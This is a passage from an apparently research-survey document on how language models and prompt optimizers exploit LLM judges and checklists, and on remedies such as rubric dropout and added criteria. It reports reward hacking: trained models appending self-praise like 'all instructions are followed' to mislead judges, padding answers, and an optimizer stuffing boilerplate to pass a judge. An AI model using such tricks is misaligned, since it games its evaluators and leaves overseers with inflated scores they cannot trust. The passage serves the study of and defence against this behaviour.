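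The length of the references probably did affect the results. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on references from different models, those from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the lowest average score, 34.6, even though chatbot users ranked Gemini highest of these models. References from the small Llama-3.1-8B gave 41.9. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but training capped answers at 512. However good an answer was, it would lose roughly 27% of its score to the brevity penalty if it reached the cap, and more if it was shorter.

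Two further checks suggest that BLEU training improved more than the appearance of answers. An automatic fact-checker that searches the web found support for a larger share of the BLEU-trained model's claims than of the reward-model-trained model's on all three sets of questions. On short factual questions, the shares were 63.9% and 56.0%. However, a wrong answer can still score well on this measure, because safe background claims count as much as the answer itself. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, but 16 of its 19 claims passed, including that she had lived through both world wars.

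In the other check, two people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model-trained one in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Ties count in its favour, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. Both raters co-wrote the paper, and the researchers removed openers such as "Certainly!" from the answers beforehand.

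Models trained with reference-based judges could plausibly learn to copy the reference's style, but this is not yet confirmed. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues measured whether trained models came to resemble their references in wording or structure on new questions. Chang and colleagues found no loss on creative tasks, where training with BLEU scored 66.7 and training with the reward model scored 67.2. Jiang and colleagues report that their reward preserved the diversity of answers. Both findings are some evidence against the concern that a single reference makes all answers alike, but both studies used formulas rather than judges to compute the reward.

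To test directly whether a judge rewards the style of its references, researchers could train two copies of a model against the same judge, using equally accurate references from a different model family for each copy. The judge would be rewarding style if each copy's answers to new questions grew closer in phrasing and layout to those of the family that wrote its references, while accuracy on program-checked questions stayed the same.

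## Revision loops and prompt search with anchored judges

A developer can optimize text against a judge without training a model, by having a model revise its answers or by searching for better prompts. Both processes can still exploit the judge because they keep whatever it scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

### What the optimizer sees

Some prompt optimizers use only the score as feedback. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one called OPRO, which shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks it to propose a better one. An optimizer like this has to find a useful technique by chance before it can build on it.

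Some prompt optimizers use written comments as well as scores. *GEPA* (2025) passes written feedback, such as compiler error messages, to the model that revises the prompt, and a judge's remarks on each criterion can serve the same purpose. In *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a model identified the dimensions on which an AI tutor scored lowest, edited the tutor's prompt to address them, and kept the edit if the score rose. With comments, the optimizer doesn't have to guess what the judge objected to, even if the objection is mistaken.

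A model may also see the anchor itself. It can then work through a checklist item by item, or copy a reference answer outright.

Cook and colleagues' TICK used checklists both to revise answers and to choose among them. A later benchmark, *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), varied how much of the checklist the model could see. It has 1,000 difficult problems with about ten yes-or-no items each, and it let models revise their answers four times. The table shows the share of final answers that met every item.

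| What the model saw before revising | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist, without marks | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The items its last answer had failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Without help, the models hardly improved on their first answers, which scored 4.7% and 29.5%. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist, the models fixed the revealed items and barely improved on the hidden ones. Most of the gain therefore comes from satisfying the listed items, and little of it extends to unlisted qualities.

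The high scores also overstate the models' skill at revision. The same judge used the same checklist to give feedback and to assign the final grade, so any credit it gave by mistake counts as success. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so feedback that lists an unmet item can reveal part of the solution.

Developers can use an anchor to guide revisions without showing it to the writer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge read the checklist and picked one to three general kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. It then wrote its comments in a separate step, without the checklist. After one revision, scores from a stronger grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The study did not compare this method with simply asking for another draft, so it is unclear how much the checklist helped.

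Testing on different criteria is more informative than regrading with the same ones. In *RubricsTree*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice. They either put these criteria in the model's standing instructions or had a judge apply the relevant ones to a first draft and return the results for one revision. On HealthBench-Hard, whose criteria physicians wrote separately, both methods raised all eight models' scores, by a relative 18.6% to 66.4%. The instructions alone produced much of the gain.

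The improvement was mostly in completeness and context awareness. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained models also became more complete, but judges without a checklist rated their answers worse overall. Better coverage on HealthBench therefore doesn't show that users would prefer the revised answers.

### Comments from a judge that lacks the requirements

Kumar and colleagues, whose judges became much more accurate when given the source material, also tested what happens when a model revises its answers using such a judge's comments. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B had written 1,080 answers to IFEval instructions, which contained 1,664 constraints, such as length and keyword requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on each answer, and the model that wrote it revised it once. A program then checked the constraints, so the judge's errors could not affect the scoring.

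| What the model received before revising | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Comments from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| Constraint labels from a judge that saw the instruction | 85% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that saw the instruction | 88% |
| A true list of the unmet constraints | 90% |

The original answers met 84% of the constraints, so the uninformed judge's comments made them considerably worse. The request to revise is a control that separates the effect of the comments from the effect of a second attempt, since the model still has the instruction and can notice its own mistakes. In the control, the model fixed 98 violations and introduced 56. With the uninformed comments, it fixed almost as many, 90, but introduced 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the constraints broken this way, and edits aimed at something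 else broke the other 146.

The damage grew with each round. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Over the same three rounds, the share rose to 89.9% in the control and to 93.1% with the true list.

Many developers might forget to include a system prompt in what they show a judge. To imitate this mistake in an exploratory test, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request with every requirement about format, length, keywords and structure removed. The share of constraints met fell by 8.0 points, and two repeat runs gave falls of 8.0 and 8.4 points. The fall was 12.0 points when the judge saw only the answer, though few developers would hide the whole task.

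Showing the judge some of the constraints removed the harm. When the judge saw a random 63% of them, revision raised the share of constraints met by 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 when it saw them all. An incomplete list can therefore be nearly as useful as a complete one for a single revision, although one round gives a model little opportunity to exploit what the list omits.

The form of the feedback mattered less than its accuracy. On the same 300 answers, the gain was 5.9 points with written comments, 3.6 with a bare score from 1 to 5 and 1.3 with constraint labels. The judge wrongly flagged 60.5% of the satisfied constraints when it gave labels and 51.9% when it wrote comments. Feedback on each criterion can lead the model to break something that was already right, even though it sounds more precise than a general remark.

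Even the informed comments did no better than the control, a request for revision without comments, which also gained 5.9 points. But on arithmetic problems that request lowered accuracy from 88% to 69%, so it isn't a safe default either. The results also depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed comments improved results by 7.1 points on instructions, 15.7 on factual questions and 5.7 on arithmetic, while uninformed comments still did harm on all three.

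These experiments measure how much harm wrong comments do. They don't test for exploitation in the strict sense, where the judge's own rating rises as the answers get worse.

### Essay revision with a shared scoring guide

An earlier paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), did find such a divergence. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, with the same model as both writer and judge. In both roles, the model was given a scoring guide that described four qualities (depth, detail, style, and conventions such as grammar) and included sample essays with scores. Three people graded each version using the same guide, without seeing the other drafts.

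With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation, the easiest of the four qualities to check. On the others, human scores levelled off after one round or declined. GPT-4 also gave scores that were too high, but human scores for its essays were still improving at the end.

The judge's exposure to earlier drafts may have been more of a problem than the essays. A copy of GPT-3.5 that graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts stayed close to the human scores. If the essays had come to exploit the judge's tastes, this copy should have overrated them too. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the judge and writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads both roles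 to misread the guide in the same way. The judge may also tend to score each draft higher than the last, in which case grading every draft in a fresh conversation would help.

The scoring guide didn't prevent the inflation. We can't tell whether the guide reduced it, because the experiment wasn't also run without the guide.

### How a criterion becomes a standing instruction

A bad comment in a revision loop spoils one answer, but a bad instruction from prompt search applies to every question. In an invented example, a developer tunes a health assistant's prompt on ten questions, each with a checklist of five equally weighted criteria. Six of the checklists include "mentions side effects". With the starting prompt, the assistant meets three other criteria on every question and mentions side effects in two of the six answers where the checklist requires it. It therefore meets 32 of 50 criteria,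 for an average score of 0.64.

The judge's comments on the other four answers point out that side effects are missing, so the optimizer tries two new instructions.

| Added instruction | "Mentions side effects" met | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 | 0.64 |
| "If the user is deciding whether to take a medicine, mention its side effects." | 5 of 6 | 0.70 |
| "Always list the side effects of any medicine you mention." | 6 of 6 | 0.72 |

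The assistant misjudges the condition once, so the blunter instruction scores higher. The blunter instruction loses no points on the other four questions because no criterion penalizes an unnecessary list. Later, a user writes, "My father died last month. How do I get rid of his leftover heart tablets?" The assistant explains that a pharmacy will take them, then unnecessarily lists dizziness, a slow pulse and cold hands.

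The judge made no mistakes in this search. The problem is that the checklists reward mentioning side effects where they matter and have no items about them elsewhere. A lenient judge would make this worse, because if it accepted "all medicines can have side effects" as a mention, the assistant could end every answer with that sentence and earn the same 0.72.

*AdaGEPA* (2026) identifies the general difficulty that feedback from a few examples is used to change a prompt for the whole task. It addresses this by choosing those examples partly according to the current prompt's weaknesses, but that doesn't add a missing criterion to the checklist.

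### Prompt search against real judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which a prompt optimizer exploited a judge in commercial document review. An AI system had to explain what was wrong with each clause of a contract, and the judge checked whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

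This is a rare direct example of an optimizer matching the surface of a reference answer, but the account is brief, and the test sets with written explanations had only 9 to 19 cases. No set of that size can produce both percentages, so the two rates seem to cover different numbers of cases. Finding a fault and explaining it are also different skills, so unchanged precision doesn't prove that the explanations were no better.

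In another of Wahi's searches, an optimizer rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of software closer to reference ratings. It replaced the entire scoring guide, which was the judge's anchor, with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings in the expected format, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search kept the broken prompt.

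Testing the winning prompt on new questions wouldn't necessarily reveal exploitation of the judge. On Wahi's largest test set, an optimized prompt gained 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and 10.5 points, or only two cases, on 19 others. This is some evidence that the prompt was not just fitted to particular cases. However, the same judge graded both groups, so a phrase that fooled it in the first group would also fool it in the second.

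A judge that was not used in the revision loop gives a better check on the improvement. *Autorubric* used Gemini-3-Flash to grade the outputs of a one-line prompt against ten criteria, then used the failed criteria as feedback for rewriting the prompt. In one run the score rose from 0.46 to 0.89. GPT-5.4-mini scored the original prompt higher than Gemini had and the rewritten prompts lower, so part of the gain was probably specific to the first judge.

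Other gains have persisted when the judge changed. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) searched for prompts without human-labelled examples, then had judges from several model families compare the resulting answers with references. Its prompts outperformed a rival optimizer's prompts with every judge.

The strictness of the judge used for optimization also affects how well prompts transfer to other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts optimized for a lenient judge did well with strict judges, sometimes better than prompts optimized for the strict judges themselves. Prompts optimized for strict judges transferred less well to lenient ones. This is surprising if lenient judges give more false credit. The reason may be that optimizing for a strict judge ties a prompt to that judge's particular demands.

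### Changing the anchor but not the optimizer

No published experiment seems to run the same prompt optimizer with and without an anchor and then test the resulting prompts on new questions against a separate standard. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents*, come closest by comparing two versions of a checklist. Their system turns chemistry papers on catalysis into structured records. At each of two stages, an optimizer revised the system's prompts five times, using a judge's comments on four papers.

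The model-written checklist stayed fixed in one run, while in the other the judge could add criteria for recurring failures, such as broken links between records. At most three added criteria could be active at a time. GPT-5.6 Terra then scored the results on 50 new papers against two sets of expert-written criteria that the optimizer had not used.

| Checklist during the search | Quality of the records | Scientific context |
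|---|---|---|
| No search | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| Fixed | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Adaptive | 84.5 | 84.4 |

Both checklists improved results on criteria they didn't contain, which suggests that the optimizer did more than fit the prompts to the checklist. The adaptive checklist's advantage is less certain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.13 to 4.85 points for record quality and 0.45 to 4.40 for scientific context. The final checklist also influenced which round's prompts were kept, so some of the advantage may come from better selection.

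The same model judged both the search and this comparison, so its errors could affect both sets of scores. But GPT-5.5 also rated the adaptive system above the unoptimized one, and people who compared the records without knowing which system produced them preferred the adaptive system's for overall quality on all ten papers they checked. The judges can compare each record with the original paper, which probably helps.

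With the adaptive checklist, the prompts from the last round scored 82.4 and 81.1, two to three points below the selected prompts, so even five rounds can be too many.

Dong and colleagues didn't run a search that used an overall rating instead of a checklist. The closest evidence for that comparison still comes from training, especially from Viswanathan and colleagues, who used the same judge with and without a checklist.

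### What carries over from training

Systematic false credit and missing criteria should cause problems in prompt search as they do in training, because changing the optimizer doesn't correct the judge's errors or add the missing criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), training a model on one set of criteria lowered its score on a later set from 10.4 to 7.0. A prompt written to satisfy the first set could presumably lower the later score too.

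Luck matters less in prompt search than in choosing among single answers. In the earlier illustration with ten criteria, keeping the highest-scoring of 64 equally good answers raised the score by about 2.1 points through random false credit. If the same judge scored answers to 50 questions from each of 64 equally good prompts, the luckiest prompt would beat the average by only about 0.25 points, because random errors mostly cancel out. A phrase that always earned false credit on one unmet criterion would add 0.9 points to every answer. Prompt search on a reasonably large set of questions therefore filters out lucky scores but keeps phrases that earn false credit on every question.

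An optimizer that reads the judge's comments may also find some tricks sooner. Wang and colleagues suspected that two of their planted biases went unexploited because the model rarely produced the rewarded style by chance. Such an optimizer can instruct the model to use that style.

On the other hand, a prompt can only elicit what the model can already do. Many searches also stop after a few rounds, while Wang and colleagues' models began to produce self-praise only after more than 450 training steps. Prompt search is therefore less likely to produce behaviors that take many steps to develop.

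Prompts also have the advantage of being readable. A developer who sees "Always list the side effects of any medicine you mention" can guess what will go wrong and restore the previous version, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights. Wahi (2026) warns in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a readable instruction can still have unexpected effects, and that one added line may change behaviour more than a long addition. Unlike the drift penalty in GRPO, a limit on the number of edits to a prompt doesn't measure how far a model's outputs have moved, so a developer who relies on one would still have to compare answers from before and after the change.

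## Experiments that change the checklist to prevent exploitation

Changing the optimizer doesn't remove judge error or supply missing criteria, so several groups have changed the checklist itself. Some vary which criteria count at each training step, and others add criteria before or during training. Adding a criterion helps little if the judge misapplies it, and varying the selection can't make up for criteria missing from the full checklist.

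### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues start from the idea that a fixed checklist gives a model a fixed target. Many of their training checklists contain general criteria such as "well-organized", so a model could earn that credit on every question by learning to open each answer with a bulleted summary.

They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers on two separate tests: HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, for science. Both tests have their own checklists, which share no criteria with the training data.

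With ordinary training, the score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The science model had lost about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Its late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

Dropout leaves a random 30% or 50% of each checklist's criteria out of the reward at each step, but always keeps at least three. The judge still grades the whole checklist in one call, and a program discards the verdicts on the omitted criteria, so the method adds almost no computation.

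All 16 answers to a question must share the same selection of criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. In the warfarin example, four criteria have positive weights, and the answer meets the two worth 5 and 4 but misses the two worth 3 each. It scores $9/12 = 0.75$ without the painkiller criterion, which it misses, and $4/10 = 0.40$ without the criterion on avoiding ibuprofen, which it meets. If each answer had its own selection, two identical answers could get these two scores, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other.

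With a shared selection, dropout doesn't change which answers GRPO favours on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. Let $a_k$ be the number of points by which criterion $k$ puts an answer ahead of its group's average. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k a_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2.$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. At 50% dropout, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that fools the judge on one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

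The same reasoning suggests a weakness in dropout. An answer that touches vaguely on many topics can earn false credit on many criteria at once, and dropout does not distinguish this from a broad improvement. An answer that leads because it alone names the safe painkiller deserves its lead but gets a noisier reward.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If $r$ criteria express the same requirement, independent dropout at rate $f$ removes all of them with probability $f^r$. At a 50% rate, this is 0.25 for two copies and 0.125 for three, so a trick that satisfies every copy usually still earns credit from the copies that remain. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group as a unit.

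One of their checklists concerns a common elbow injury in small children. One criterion requires the answer to say that the injury becomes less common after age 5 and very rare after 7, and another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" with the same facts. The grouping put these two together, but it mistakenly separated two criteria about the peak age of 2 to 3 years.

### A slower decline

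The table shows scores from the stronger judge, in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Test and model size | No dropout, best | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, best | 50% dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
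| ResearchQA, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised scores late in training by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 points on ResearchQA. Every setting showed a gain except 50% dropout with the smallest medical model.

The HealthBench-Hard gains are uncertain. The largest was from 23.2 to 26.2, with the 4-billion-parameter model, but when Yang and colleagues ran that setting again, the late score was 23.1, no better than without dropout. The two runs differed by more than any gain on this test. The ResearchQA results are more convincing because all six dropout runs beat their baselines, several by a wide margin.

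The same repeat affects the evidence for Block Dropout, which beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of test and model size. The 2.8-point gain compares the later of each method's two runs, 25.9 against 23.1. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 25.1 and independent dropout scored 26.2.

Even where dropout clearly helped, it slowed the decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. False credit remained common too. At step 600 it covered 37.9% of all medical criteria with 50% dropout and 41.5% without, and 34.7% and 43.4% of science criteria. (These are shares of all criteria, unlike the exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues, which counts only new credits.)

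A developer could instead stop ordinary training at its best checkpoint. In every row of the table, this would have scored higher than training to the end with either dropout rate, by 1.1 to 1.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 10.1 to 16.2 on ResearchQA. The comparison slightly favors early stopping, because the best of about 30 noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Luck could explain the small differences on HealthBench-Hard but is unlikely to explain those on ResearchQA. If the developer also stopped the 50% dropout runs at their best checkpoints, dropout would add between 0 and 2.3 points.

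Early stopping requires a way to recognize the peak. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is affordable for a check every 20 steps but not for grading every training answer, because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The self-internalization gap from Mahmoud and colleagues might identify the peak without a stronger judge. Dropout seems most useful as a safeguard for a developer who has neither signal or who stops too late.

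Some evidence suggests that dropout does more than delay the same decline. When false credits covered 40% of medical criteria, the largest model scored 31.3% with 50% dropout and 28.5% without. When they covered 35% of science criteria, it scored 52.5% with dropout and 50.8% without. The gap between the two methods also persisted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data. Each of these comparisons uses one run per method.

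More dropout isn't always better. In the medical runs with the largest model, 60% dropout gave a late score of 27.7%, slightly below the baseline, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ, scored 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

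Dropout addresses judge error only indirectly, by making tricks work less reliably. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such remedies don't fix defects in the checklist itself, and proposes fixing those before training starts.

### Criteria against known tricks

The easiest fix is to add a criterion against a known trick. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. Huang and colleagues had seen similar self-praise in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025).

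He et al. added two criteria to every checklist. One requires that the answer contain no oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other that its last sentence not be cut off.

These criteria were an unusually strong deterrent because an answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so self-praise could lose it the whole reward. A weighted sum would give weaker protection. Suppose self-praise persuaded the judge to credit both of the warfarin answer's missing criteria, worth 6 points in total. If an added criterion against self-praise were worth 3 points, the answer would still gain 3 points overall.

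The all-or-nothing reward also gave the best overall result, 58.1% on the AdvancedIF benchmark, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. But the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, so it favours a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

The evidence for the two added criteria is one pair of example answers and a general description. In the example, a user asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The model trained without them followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, then revised and repeated the whole set several times. He et al. say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they do not report how often such answers appeared with and without the criteria.

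They report that the complete method raised the AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%, as judged by o3-mini, which took no part in training. That gain also reflects a better training judge, whose F1 agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728 after fine-tuning on human verdicts. With the original judge, a model that had to use exactly five exclamation marks in a party invitation counted them at the end and then repeatedly rewrote the invitation.

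An added criterion doesn't stop self-praise from influencing the judge's scores on the other criteria. It fills a gap in the checklist so that a response no longer benefits from self-praise, provided the judge detects it. Blatant self-evaluation is a favourable case because it is easy to detect. When Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, for necessary content and factual correctness, their medical model's share of wins barely changed.

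*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested the model that Huang and colleagues released. It found that the model improved on several open-ended tests, especially Arena-Hard, but got worse at following instructions on IFEval and IFBench. These results don't separate the effect of any measures against exploitation from that of the rest of the training.

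### Criteria added during training

A fixed list of known tricks can't cover new ones. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore had a language model, o3-mini, write new criteria at every training step. For each question, it compared eight pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the model being trained and the other from an earlier version. It turned differences that the checklist didn't cover into new criteria and merged duplicates, which left about eight additions to the human-written list.

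Their theoretical argument concerns missing criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, and let $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{listed}}$ be the directions in which training would push the model with the full list and with the listed criteria alone. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{listed}} \rVert \le C \sum_{k\ \text{unlisted}} |w_k|,$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on the checklist. Adding a criterion that belongs in the true list lowers this upper limit on the error. The argument assumes that the judge applies each criterion correctly and that the new criteria are good ones.

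An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how the second assumption can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the checklist's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Rezaei and colleagues praise one answer for adding that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, a statement the checklist doesn't reward. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so adding a criterion for that statement would reward a mistake.

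They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives results in percent. The first three columns come from training on everyday questions, and the last column comes from training on expert science and mathematics questions.

| Checklist during training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
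| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| with fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| with criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| with criteria drawn from comparisons | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The criteria in the last row come from comparisons with the model from just before the current update. They gave the highest score in every column, but adjusting for length shrinks their advantage. Training on the human-written checklist raised the AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points but lowered the length-adjusted score by 0.2. The new criteria added a further 8.6 points before adjustment and 2.4 after, about the same as the fixed general requirements, which Rezaei and colleagues took from Viswanathan and colleagues. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, which needs no judge, is about four of its 198 questions.

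Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no part in training, also judged answers to held-out questions. On everyday questions, the model won 68.2% of comparisons with the new criteria, up from 62.2% with the human-written checklist. On expert questions, it won 56.5%, up from 51.8%. These results are independent evidence that the answers improved, though from only one judge, and they don't directly test exploitation. A direct test would require tracking the gap between Gemini and the training judge during training.

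In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used checklists that changed during training to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria from search results. As training went on, it read all the sampled answers to a question and what the trained model had found, then added criteria for strengths and faults the list had missed. One such fault could be copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

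The search results made the criteria more specific. About 56% of the criteria written from an initial search stated a particular fact the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written without a search. A judge can too easily credit a loosely related answer when the criterion is only that it "discusses benchmarks", and naming the benchmarks makes that mistake less likely. Training for 500 steps with fixed lists raised the average score on four tests from 54.7 to 56.7 with search-based criteria and to 55.6 with criteria written without a search.

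Updating the criteria during training raised the average score on three tests by up to 2 points, and the advantage grew as training went on. The gain is modest, but it is also confirmed outside the training setup, because the tests use human-written or human-verified criteria and different judges from the one used in training.

In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on one request, for a survey of a research field, with a single criterion that the response mention the field's first paper. The model began to include irrelevant Python code. When the checklist was updated, new criteria penalized the code and it became less common. This was an easy case because the original checklist was deliberately minimal.

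To limit the amount of grading, Shao and colleagues kept only the added criteria on which the answers differed most. They therefore drop a criterion against a trick once no sampled answer uses it, and GPT-4.1 would have to detect the trick again if it returned. This selection also resembles POW3R's weighting, which did worse than no intervention in the dropout experiments. Regularly replacing the criteria may avoid POW3R's problem, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

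Both methods need extra model calls throughout training, though not necessarily to an expensive model. Shao and colleagues still saw a gain of 4.4 points after 1,000 steps when they used Qwen3-8B as both judge and criterion writer, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models. Changing the checklist also means that rewards from different steps no longer measure the same thing, whereas frozen checklists like those in *OpenBioRQ* keep scores comparable.

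### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues also add criteria, but before training, and choose them to distinguish the best answers from one another. Their theoretical argument in *Chasing the Tail* starts from the model that optimization would produce if it balanced the judge's score perfectly against a penalty for drifting from the original model. Put the original model's answers in order from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by the judge's score, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality, on the same scale, of the answer at position $u$. The optimized model's average quality is then

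$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization. The exponential gives most of the weight to answers near the top. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of the judge's ranking gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

| Judge's ranking, with $\beta = 0.1$ | Average true quality after optimization |
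|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 |
| Worst half of answers in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Best half of answers in reverse order | 0.60 |

So confusing bad answers with terrible ones has almost no effect, while confusion among the best answers wastes most of the possible gain. But the theorem assumes that an answer's score depends only on its true quality. It doesn't cover errors caused by a style preference, such as giving two equally good answers different scores because one contains self-praise.

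To apply the argument, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a checklist, then revise it to distinguish the two highest-scoring answers from a pool. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised checklist included a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

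They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the checklists, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. The table shows the results for medicine. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to Qwen3-8B.

| Checklist | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
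| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| The same, with answers from 16 different models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and also judged the win rates, so those rates aren't independent evidence, and they can rise without a gain on HealthBench. In another experiment, adding a stronger model's answers to a reward model's training data raised the win rate of the model trained with that reward model from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at about 30.3%. The 5-point HealthBench gain from revised checklists is better evidence because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. Scores on a finance test with expert-written criteria also rose, from 26.9% to 30.2%.

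The revised checklists were still poor at choosing between strong answers, which is the task that matters most according to the theorem. Zhang and colleagues found that the checklists' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences on these answers rose from 40.3% to between 47.9% and 49.2% after four revisions. They counted ties as errors, so part of the improvement may come from fewer ties.

This method mainly addresses missing criteria. It requires collecting strong answers to every question and revising every checklist several times before training. It may also strengthen the incentive to pad answers, since the most common type of revision added a requirement for an explicit statement or justification, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that their models gained mostly on criteria for including something. In longer runs, models trained on the initial checklists peaked early and then declined quickly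 on both win rate and HealthBench. Models trained on the fully revised checklists also declined, but much later.
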